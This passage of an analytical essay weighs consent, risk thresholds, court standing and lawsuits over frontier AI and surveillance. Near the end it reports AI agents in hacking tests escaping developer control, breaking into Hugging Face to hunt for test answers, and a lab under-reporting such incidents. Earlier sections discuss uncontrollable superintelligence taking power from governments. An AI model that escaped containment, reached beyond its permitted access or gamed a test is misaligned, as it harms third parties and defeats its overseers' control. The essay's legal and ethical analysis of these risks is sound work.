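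Timing matters more for the benefits office than for tobacco, because the cost of changing course grows as its former staff forget the work. If parliament had required the office to keep a tenth of its staff, at €10 million a year, somebody would always have known how to run the system, and the office would still have saved €50 million a year. If this cut the cost of rebuilding the department from €600 million to €200 million, going back to human staff would average €120 million a year over ten years instead of €160 million, even if no rival existed. Parliament could easily pass such a rule in the first year, but by the fifth it would first have to find staff who knew the work.

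## Does frontier AI need the consent of the people it puts at risk?

Parliament could regain control of its benefits office, slowly and at some expense, but nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed most people, and some people who build frontier AI think it might cause one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment science), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considers today's models low-risk, so his estimate mostly concerns systems companies may build next.

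Requiring a company to get consent from everyone whose life it risks, as a surgeon must from a patient, seems obvious but may rule out nearly everything. Individual rights have the opposite problem with surveillance, where they forbid too little because people have clicked "agree" or can't point to an injury.

### The problem of paralysis

If everyone had a right not to face any risk of death without her consent, hardly anyone could do anything. A man who drives to work exposes every pedestrian on his route to a small chance of dying. Airlines endanger people who live under flight paths, and a neighbour who cooks with gas endangers the whole building. None of them could get consent from everyone they put at risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

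Dropping the right and allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms is also unattractive, since a company could then endanger one village to save a large city a few minutes a day. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) looks for a middle way by counting the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people who bear them. The driver has a claim to get to work, and a theory that ignored such claims would forbid everyone to drive, including the pedestrians it was meant to protect.

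Here is an ordinary activity that gives each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, next to frontier AI on Hubinger's estimate, with both imposed on eight billion people:

| | Ordinary activity | Frontier AI at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 800 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 10% |

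A 10% risk of death is 100,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk. Someone exposed to a new one-in-a-million risk every day would take about 288 years to build up a 10% chance of dying. So perhaps AI companies need consent and drivers don't because AI companies impose a much larger risk.

### Drawing a line

On this view, a risk violates someone's rights only above some threshold. One precedent for applying a threshold to the whole world comes from the Second World War, when American physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been above roughly three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later said there had never been any real chance. If Compton's threshold was the right one, a 10% risk is about 33,000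 times the limit.

Few people on either side of the debate demand zero risk. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), an opponent of building superintelligence soon asks only that the risk of everyone dying be very low, and far lower than it is now.

Any particular risk threshold looks arbitrary, and it presumably has to depend on the size of the harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of a broken finger matters less than the same chance of death. A worse problem for AI is that nobody can measure the risk. People who estimate the danger of AI have to rely on judgement because they have nothing like the century of accident statistics that exists for driving.

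### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such judgements from a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, read each other's answers and reasons, and can change their minds. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds.

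They considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, and each expert estimated only the ones he or she knew about. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new protections, and again on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. These are some of the average chances they gave of catastrophe:

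| Risk | No new protections | Pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With protections, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The closest category to surveillance was loss of privacy. It isn't among the five, so the experts must have put it between 5% and about 10% with protections in place.

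"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the loss threshold. The panelists were also AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, who may worry more than most people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that forecasting tournaments, using a much stricter definition of 800 million deaths, estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

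A death toll of 800 million is a tenth of humanity, so the tournament figures imply a risk to each person of between 10 and 350 in a million. An American's risk of dying on the roads over five years is about 600 in a million. If the forecasters are right, frontier AI endangers each American less than traffic does, but Hubinger's estimate would put the risk above any sensible threshold.

A threshold for each person's risk can also allow a large chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills a million people, and that everyone is equally exposed. Each person's risk is 20% × 1 million ÷ 8 billion, or 25 in a million, far below the traffic figure. A rule that set its threshold at the traffic figure would therefore permit a 20% chance of a million deaths. Society has a strong complaint even though each individual's is weak, because cities, hospitals and governments would have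 to survive losing all those people at once.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who should deal with these risks. For nearly every risk, the experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated the affected public 2 or 3 for responsibility and 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Airline passengers depend on engineers and regulators in the same way, but aviation has compulsory standards and liability that keep engineers careful. Saeri and colleagues think comparable arrangements for AI are missing or only beginning to develop, which leaves the responsible companies under little pressure to act.

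### Paying for the risk

Another way to avoid paralysis is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate the victims. On this view, a driver doesn't need a pedestrian's permission because, if he hits her, his insurer will pay. But money is a poor substitute for a lost leg, and it can't compensate a pedestrian who is killed, though it can support her children.

A company cannot compensate anyone after everyone dies, but it could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, or about $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, a company would owe each person $1 million for a 10% risk, or $8 quadrillion in total, around seventy times the world's annual output. Even that is too low, since people want proportionately more money for larger risks and many would refuse this one at any price.

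Compensation matters a good deal after smaller catastrophes, because they leave survivors. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society. A developer whose model helped someone shut down a city's hospitals would face that question. The threat of paying might also make the developer more careful beforehand, but not about a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets, because a company can't lose more than it has.

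### A fair exchange of risks

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more promising account of why driving is acceptable. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a fair social system of risk-taking can override a person's right if it works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel.

This explains what is wrong with dumping toxic waste beside a village that gets nothing from the factory, and it also explains the trouble with frontier AI. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable danger on a software engineer in San Francisco. The farmer may get better medical advice and cheaper tools from AI, but the largest gains would probably go to the companies and countries that developed it first.

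Developers could improve the exchange by sharing profits, technology and decision-making power. That would help a great deal if the risk were as small as that of a new vaccine. With a 10% risk of death, the advantage is still doubtful, because the farmer has to survive to benefit and might prefer the life she already has.

### Would people agree if somebody asked?

Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because almost anyone would want them to. Perhaps companies may likewise impose a risk that reasonable people would accept. This argument works well for ambulances, because the pedestrians they endanger may someday need one.

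Doctors presume consent only when a patient can't answer, so the practice doesn't justify presuming the consent of eight billion people who can. It is also unclear what they would reasonably say, since they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a large risk for an early cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old might not. Even if everyone were reasonable and well informed, we wouldn't know whose answer to use.

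T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), judges acts by people's reasonable objections instead of their agreement. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. For risks, the judgment depends on whether people's objections are considered before or after it is known who will be harmed.

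Before the outcome is known (ex ante), a pedestrian can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a weak objection compared with the benefit of being able to travel. The objection to a 10% chance is 100,000 times stronger, so this version allows driving but counts strongly against frontier AI. Like a personal threshold, however, it gives little weight to a million deaths spread over the whole world, because they add only 25 in a million to anyone's risk and so give no one a strong objection.

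Once the outcome is known (ex post), the pedestrian who died has an objection to her death that no one else's convenience outweighs. This seems to bring paralysis back. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as tenable, while granting that it appears to prohibit many valuable activities.

A simple version of the ex post view gives a worse result when applied to the first table above. The ordinary activity is practically certain to kill somebody, who would then have a decisive objection, while AI has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Someone who refuses to add up objections would have to conclude that the ordinary activity is more objectionable, even though its expected death toll is 100,000 times smaller.

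That can't be right. The natural repair is to let the number of people affected count when the harm is large enough. Scanlon's own treatment of accidents suggests another, which is to ask what precautions people can reasonably demand and let builders build if they take proper care. But specialists don't agree on what proper care would be for frontier AI, let alone whether any company is taking it.

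### A demand for public authorisation

So there are good reasons to treat a 10% risk of extinction differently from driving, but none of them justifies giving each person a veto. The alternative is to ask people collectively. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatures.

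The statement doesn't define "strong" or "public". It requires both public support and scientific agreement on safety, so it treats neither consent nor safety as enough. Even an informed public couldn't choose to take the risk before scientists agreed. Requiring public support when scientists are already satisfied makes sense only if people could object to a safe superintelligence.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist at the institute, gives a reason why they could. He argues that no human institution could control AI far more capable than people, so whoever builds it takes control away from all governments and the people they represent. Aguirre writes that AI companies are "participating in the potential overthrow of world governments, including their own", even if they don't intend it. He concludes that such a momentous and irreversible decision belongs to humanity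 as a whole, and calls the present exclusion of nearly everyone from it "deeply wrong".

Rost's bibliography lists this essay with a subtitle that calls superintelligence built without humanity's consent "theft". The published subtitle is about closing the gates to superintelligence, so the word may not be Aguirre's, but it fits part of his argument. A thief wrongs the owner even if he looks after what he takes, and on Aguirre's account people lose control of their future even if the AI treats them well. Unlike a complaint based only on the risk of extinction, this one would not weaken as the technology became safer. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* raises a similar concern. It favours powerful but specialised systems over general ones that act on their own, so that workers don't become redundant and human values stay at the centre.

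Aguirre's argument depends heavily on his claim that nobody could control such a system, which many developers dispute. But if a company could control it, that company would have extraordinary power over everyone else, and people would still have a reason to want a say. Developers may understand AI better than voters do, but knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy."

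### What polls can tell us

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), alongside its statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the current, unregulated development.

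The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since people who decline to support the status quo may be undecided. The wording matters more than the sampling error of about two percentage points. Few people will tell an interviewer that they want an unsafe machine, and "until it's provably safe" doesn't specify how long they would wait or how much risk they would accept.

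The respondents also preferred oversight like that for medicines. Drug regulators test each new pill without holding a public vote on it, and the public either trusts them or complains to its representatives. The poll therefore supports the statement's demand for safety more strongly than its demand for public buy-in.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes further and predicts that voters would probably end AI development if given the choice. It cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited. The remaining 40% or so leaned neither way, and people who are concerned about AI don't necessarily want to end its development. The article makes a stronger point when it recalls that Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives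 to a governance board, a plan the company never carried out.

### People who can't wait

Asking everyone for consent takes time, and people die in the meantime. Aguirre admits that waiting would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". He hopes to reduce it with narrower tools, noting that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 100,000 times less computation than the language model GPT-4. He also argues that if humanity waits until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits.

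"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion now alive. Even if superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of more than 0.075 points would be enough.

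If the risk is 10%, a reduction of that size seems well worth a year's delay, but on the forecasters' estimates, that figure might be larger than the whole risk. A delay also might not reduce the risk at all, because careful developers might stop while careless ones caught up. That is a reason to coordinate the pace of all developers, as several AI leaders have now proposed.

Averages also hide how differently the delay affects people of different ages. About 9% of Americans aged 85 die within a year, compared with roughly one in 10,000 ten-year-olds. An 85-year-old might see superintelligence as a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill her. She may be right to accept that risk for herself, but she can't consent to it for a ten-year-old.

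### Whose vote?

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, objects that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quotes him and calls for a public vote, though its author admits to not knowing what to put on the ballot.

A vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of humanity. A worldwide vote would be dominated by Asia, which might be fair but would surprise many people who call for public buy-in. Children, who make up nearly a third of the world's population and have the most to lose, wouldn't vote. If the rule were unanimity, one person could stop everything, and if it were a majority, billions of people might face a risk they had voted against. As with consent assemblies, the losers would have had their votes counted in a fair decision, but they wouldn't have waived any claim.

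"Should companies build superintelligence?" would be a bad ballot question because the answer depends on facts nobody has yet. Voters are better placed to decide how small the risk must be, how the benefits should be shared and which powers no machine or company should hold. Scientists could then judge whether a given system meets those conditions, so the statement's two demands would have separate roles.

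### Have governments already said yes?

Someone might reply that the public's representatives have already decided. Legislatures can prohibit a technology, so they authorise frontier AI by letting companies build it, just as they allowed cars without a referendum. Voters who want a ban can elect people who promise one, and some politicians have at least discussed the idea. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence early in 2026.

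This is a serious argument when a country can later reverse its decision to allow a technology. Rost describes a theory in which governments act as trustees, who may take risks on behalf of people who never chose those risks if they act in those people's interest and the people can revoke the arrangement. A parliament can close a dangerous bridge it permitted, but revoking its permission for a superintelligence wouldn't stop one that had already escaped control.

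Permission is also a poor guide to what a government wants. Two governments might each prefer that both stop, yet let their own companies continue because each expects the other to go on. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Inaction is weak evidence of agreement; European courts, for example, don't accept a box ticked in advance as consent to a tracking cookie.

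The argument is weakest across borders, because Congress doesn't represent anyone in Malawi. International law has dealt with a small version of this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which would be harder to provide for a risk from AI than for ruined crops.

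## Can a court hear a case when no one can prove a personal injury?

Farmers near the Trail smelter could at least see what the fumes had done to their crops, but people harmed by an AI system often can't see the harm. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha describes three obstacles that keep such harms out of court.

The "knowledge gap problem" is that people don't know about the harm or can't prove its cause. For example, a job applicant's rejection may not mention the program that ranked her. The "threshold problem" arises when each person loses too little to justify a lawsuit. The "egocentrism problem" arises when people accept a practice because they gain something from it. They seem to have waived their right, so it is harder for anyone else to invoke it for them, even if the practice also hurts people who gained nothing.

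Suppose a company's pricing software overcharges 10 million customers by $2 each. The company gains $20 million, but a customer would pay $405 just to file a case in an American federal court. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, partly solves this. But if the lawyers take $5 million and each payment costs $1 to send, each customer receives only 50 cents.

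Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a claim that it had passed people's search terms to the websites they clicked on. About 129 million people were in the class, so after fees each would have received around four cents, and the settlement directed the money to universities and other organisations instead. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts hadn't decided whether any user had suffered a real injury.

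Consumers can also give up the right to bring a class action by agreeing to terms they haven't read. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause in their contract that required customers to bring claims individually, usually before a private arbitrator.

### What American federal courts demand

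Before a federal court considers whether anyone broke the law, the person suing must have standing, which normally means a personal and concrete injury. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement to secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a case about Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had sued in 2008, on the day the law took effect. They spoke regularly with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person.

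The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He said their claim depended on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the plaintiffs' conversations. The cost of the flights didn't give them standing either, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a danger that may not exist. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the dissenters that the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

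Alito's test has an odd result when a harm is certain but its victims are unknown. If a programme intercepts the calls of 10,000 people out of a million, it has certainly violated someone's privacy, but each of the million can show only a 1% chance that her own calls were intercepted.

Another federal court had dealt with this problem differently in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the chemical at about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get cancer, and the court accepted that as enough to hear the case. But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its members would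 be harmed.

Alito also answered the complaint that nobody would ever be able to sue. He wrote that this would be no reason to find standing even if it were true, and that the government had to tell criminal defendants when it used such evidence against them. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and they began only in October 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

One leaked document was an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Because of the leak, the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could prove that the government had its records and get its case heard. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

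*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) raised the same issue for files held by a company. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his credit report said he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names to those on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

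The Supreme Court, again by five to four, held that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the false alert, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The alert had to cause a real harm of a kind that courts traditionally recognised, such as damage to a reputation, and Congress couldn't create such a harm just by passing a law against careless files.

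The comparison to a letter in a drawer understates how likely the files were to be sent. TransUnion sent out 23% of them in seven months, and at that rate it would have sent about 73% within three years. Kavanaugh accepted that a serious and imminent risk could justify an order to stop a practice, but not damages. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their own legal rights without proving further harm.

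This reasoning applies to a government database that officials haven't yet misused. For Pettit, the file already harms the person it describes, but that person usually can't sue in an American federal court until someone uses it.

### What the European Court of Human Rights accepts

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against Council of Europe states. Roman Zakharov, a magazine publisher in St Petersburg, complained to it that Russia made phone companies install equipment that gave the security service, the FSB, direct access to everyone's calls. Russian courts had dismissed his case because he couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his calls.

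In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights heard a challenge to a surveillance law from a man who could not prove that it had injured him. The court considered whether the law could affect him, as it could any user of a Russian mobile phone, and whether Russia offered an effective remedy. Applicants must show that their own situation puts them at risk of surveillance only if the country offers an effective remedy. Otherwise, the threat of surveillance is itself an interference with privacy.

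Zakharov won. Russian police needed a judge's permission to listen to calls, but they didn't have to show it to the phone company, so they could easily listen without it. The court awarded him his legal costs and treated the ruling itself as sufficient compensation. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, which limits what Russians gained from his victory.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) followed Snowden's disclosures about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The applicants were campaign groups, journalists and other people who thought GCHQ had probably intercepted their messages. Britain already had a special tribunal that hears such complaints without requiring proof of interception. In 2015 it found that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty International's communications longer than its rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had lost in *Clapper* partly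 because it couldn't show that anyone was intercepting its communications.

The Strasbourg court found that Britain had violated the applicants' rights to privacy and free expression. A minister, rather than someone independent, approved the interception warrants, and the warrant applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. But the court held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards throughout the process. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, warned that this opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. Easier access to a court lets people challenge a surveillance power, but the court may then approve it.

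*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) went further, because an association won standing that its members didn't have. More than 2,000 older Swiss women had formed the group to demand stronger climate policy, since heatwaves kill older women at higher rates. After Swiss courts turned the group away, the European Court of Human Rights accepted its standing. Four members in their eighties also complained individually, but the court held that heat hadn't affected them badly enough to give them standing.

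The judges let the association proceed because it was lawfully established, it existed to defend people against climate change, and it could represent them. They reasoned that people often need organisations to bring such complicated cases, and that future generations, who will bear most of the harm, can't vote on today's policies. They found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had failed to protect people's private and family life, partly because it hadn't set a proper limit on its emissions. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented because he thought the majority had exceeded the court's powers. The Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough.

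An association could make a similar argument about frontier AI, since the danger is also widespread and possibly irreversible, and would affect people not yet born. But the judges relied on broad scientific agreement about warming, while expert estimates of AI risk still differ by orders of magnitude. The judges also stressed that climate change is special and that they still don't let anyone sue just in the public interest. The Strasbourg court hears complaints against states, so the association would have to complain that a state had failed to control an AI company.

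### A thousand dollars per person

Illinois has gone furthest in making individual rights enforceable. It passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, the law behind Facebook's settlement, in 2008. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt and left customers unsure who would get their prints. Under the law, a company must explain in writing why it wants a fingerprint or face scan, get a signed release, and publish a schedule for deleting the data. Someone whose rights the company violates can claim $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately.

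In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a fourteen-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over such a violation of the state's biometric privacy law without showing any further harm. State courts aren't bound by the federal rules on standing.

Fixed damages deal well with the threshold problem. If ten million people lose $2 each, their claims are worth $20 million, but fixed damages of $1,000 each would raise the total to $10 billion. The law does less for people who don't know they have been harmed. Few people had heard of Clearview AI until the *New York Times* revealed in January 2020 what the company was doing with people's photographs. The law doesn't solve the consent problem either, since an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job.

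The ACLU and several Illinois groups, including ones that help survivors of domestic violence, sued Clearview in May 2020, seeking a court order but no damages. Under the settlement two years later, Clearview may not give most private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to work with Illinois state or local agencies, including the police, for five years, and to stop offering free trials to individual officers without their departments' knowledge. Illinois residents can block searches for their faces but must send Clearview a photograph to do so. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing.

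Other people sued Clearview for damages. To have one of these cases heard in federal court, Clearview had to argue that its own product had concretely injured the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs replied that they had alleged only a violation of the statute, which a state court could hear. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), a federal appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs and sent the case back to state court.

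Clearview couldn't have paid the damages the law allowed. If its database held photographs of only a tenth of Illinois's 12.5 million residents, $1,000 each would come to $1.25 billion, more than five times the company's estimated value of $225 million. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave class members a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. They would therefore profit if Clearview sold more searches of their faces. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because the deal didn't restrict Clearview's conduct and its value depended on the company's success.

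Businesses complain that the damages bear no relation to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, broke the law each time an employee scanned a finger to get a pay stub. The company estimated its liability at up to $17 billion, although no one had shown that the scans hurt anybody. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog in Illinois because the dog recognises faces.

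The law is also weakest against the state, because it exempts government agencies, and contractors while they work for state or local government. The ACLU's settlement left Clearview free to sell to federal agencies and to police in the rest of the country. Individual rights with fixed damages therefore changed a whole company's private business, but left much of the surveillance capacity with the state, which is Pettit's greatest worry.

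### Two suits for the public

Public prosecutors can sue in the name of the people without having to find a victim. On 16 November 2026, California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. The agents, which had been undergoing tests of their hacking skills, reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test answers.

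That injury is small for such an alarming event, and most Californians suffered none. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* therefore relies on two other theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and testing dangerous models carelessly. According to the complaint, OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

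The other theory is public nuisance, a claim that lawyers have traditionally used against things such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. It covers interference with something a community shares, in this case the safe use of any computer connected to the internet. A California appeals court extended the claim in 2017 when it held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and they eventually paid $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court declined to extend it in 2021, overturning a $465 million judgment over opioid marketing because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products.

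Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up the related profits. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions. If each occasion counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $400,000. But if every misleading statement that reached a customer counted, they could be far larger. A California court counted that way in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh, and the company had to pay $302 million.

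The case may be more useful as a way of getting answers. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order it to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. In Bovens's terms, a judge is a forum that can require an account before deciding on consequences.

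OpenAI hasn't conceded any of this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the company has made extensive efforts to understand and fix the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. He also complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it would be a weak defence if a court found the company careless.

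The suit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had filed four days earlier does cover most of the industry's leaders. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying systems more capable than the companies' best on the day of filing, and from letting AI run research into stronger systems by itself.

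Like Bonta, the groups use the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that these practices create a public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

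Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under this law. Private parties could once enforce it without any injury. After some lawyers used it to extract settlements from garages and restaurants over trivial breaches, California voters added the requirement in 2004 for private parties but not for public prosecutors.

So the nonprofits need a financial loss of their own, and Swenson reports that they claim to have diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument failed in *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs' spending didn't count as an injury. But in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policies. Time spent preparing the lawsuit would not have counted. The nonprofits may therefore get a hearing that they could not get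 in federal court, based on their staff costs even though their complaint is about the possible death of everyone.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The companies could plausibly argue that one state judge shouldn't set national policy on AI, that no one elected the groups to speak for them, and that rivals elsewhere would keep developing AI. A judge would also have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one, when it might be better at chemistry but worse at writing.

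These objections count more against a freeze than against an order to test models safely. Bonta's suit alleges specific conduct and a break-in, so a judge can hear evidence and order specific repairs. Neither case had produced a ruling by the end of November.

A lawsuit can have an effect before a court rules. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company didn't say the lawsuit was the reason, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

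### Can a company pay afterwards?

Most data protection law punishes companies for breaking a promise or skipping a required step. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, an article for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Ignacio Cofone proposes also holding them responsible for results. He compares this to driving, where someone who has working headlights and keeps to the speed limit can still be liable for hitting a person if she wasn't careful, because no list of traffic rules covers every danger.

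This would help the job applicant rejected by ten employers because of the same program. Nobody could have listed every harmful inference in advance, but a court can look back at what happened. Cofone also criticises what he calls the privacy fallacy, in which people say privacy is an important social value but act as if losing it matters only when it leads to something tangible, such as identity theft. *TransUnion* doesn't go that far, since it recognises a damaged reputation as a harm, but it gives very little to the 6,332 people whose false files were not shared with third parties.

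Under negligence law, a company also can't excuse carelessness merely by showing that the rest of its industry is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost a cargo in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried one, but the court held that the owner's should have, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. The same reasoning would weaken OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards could gain legal force in this way, as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

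The judge in the tugboat case, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < p × L

B is the cost of the precaution, p is the amount by which it cuts the chance of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose better isolation for test models costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so a careful company would pay for the isolation.

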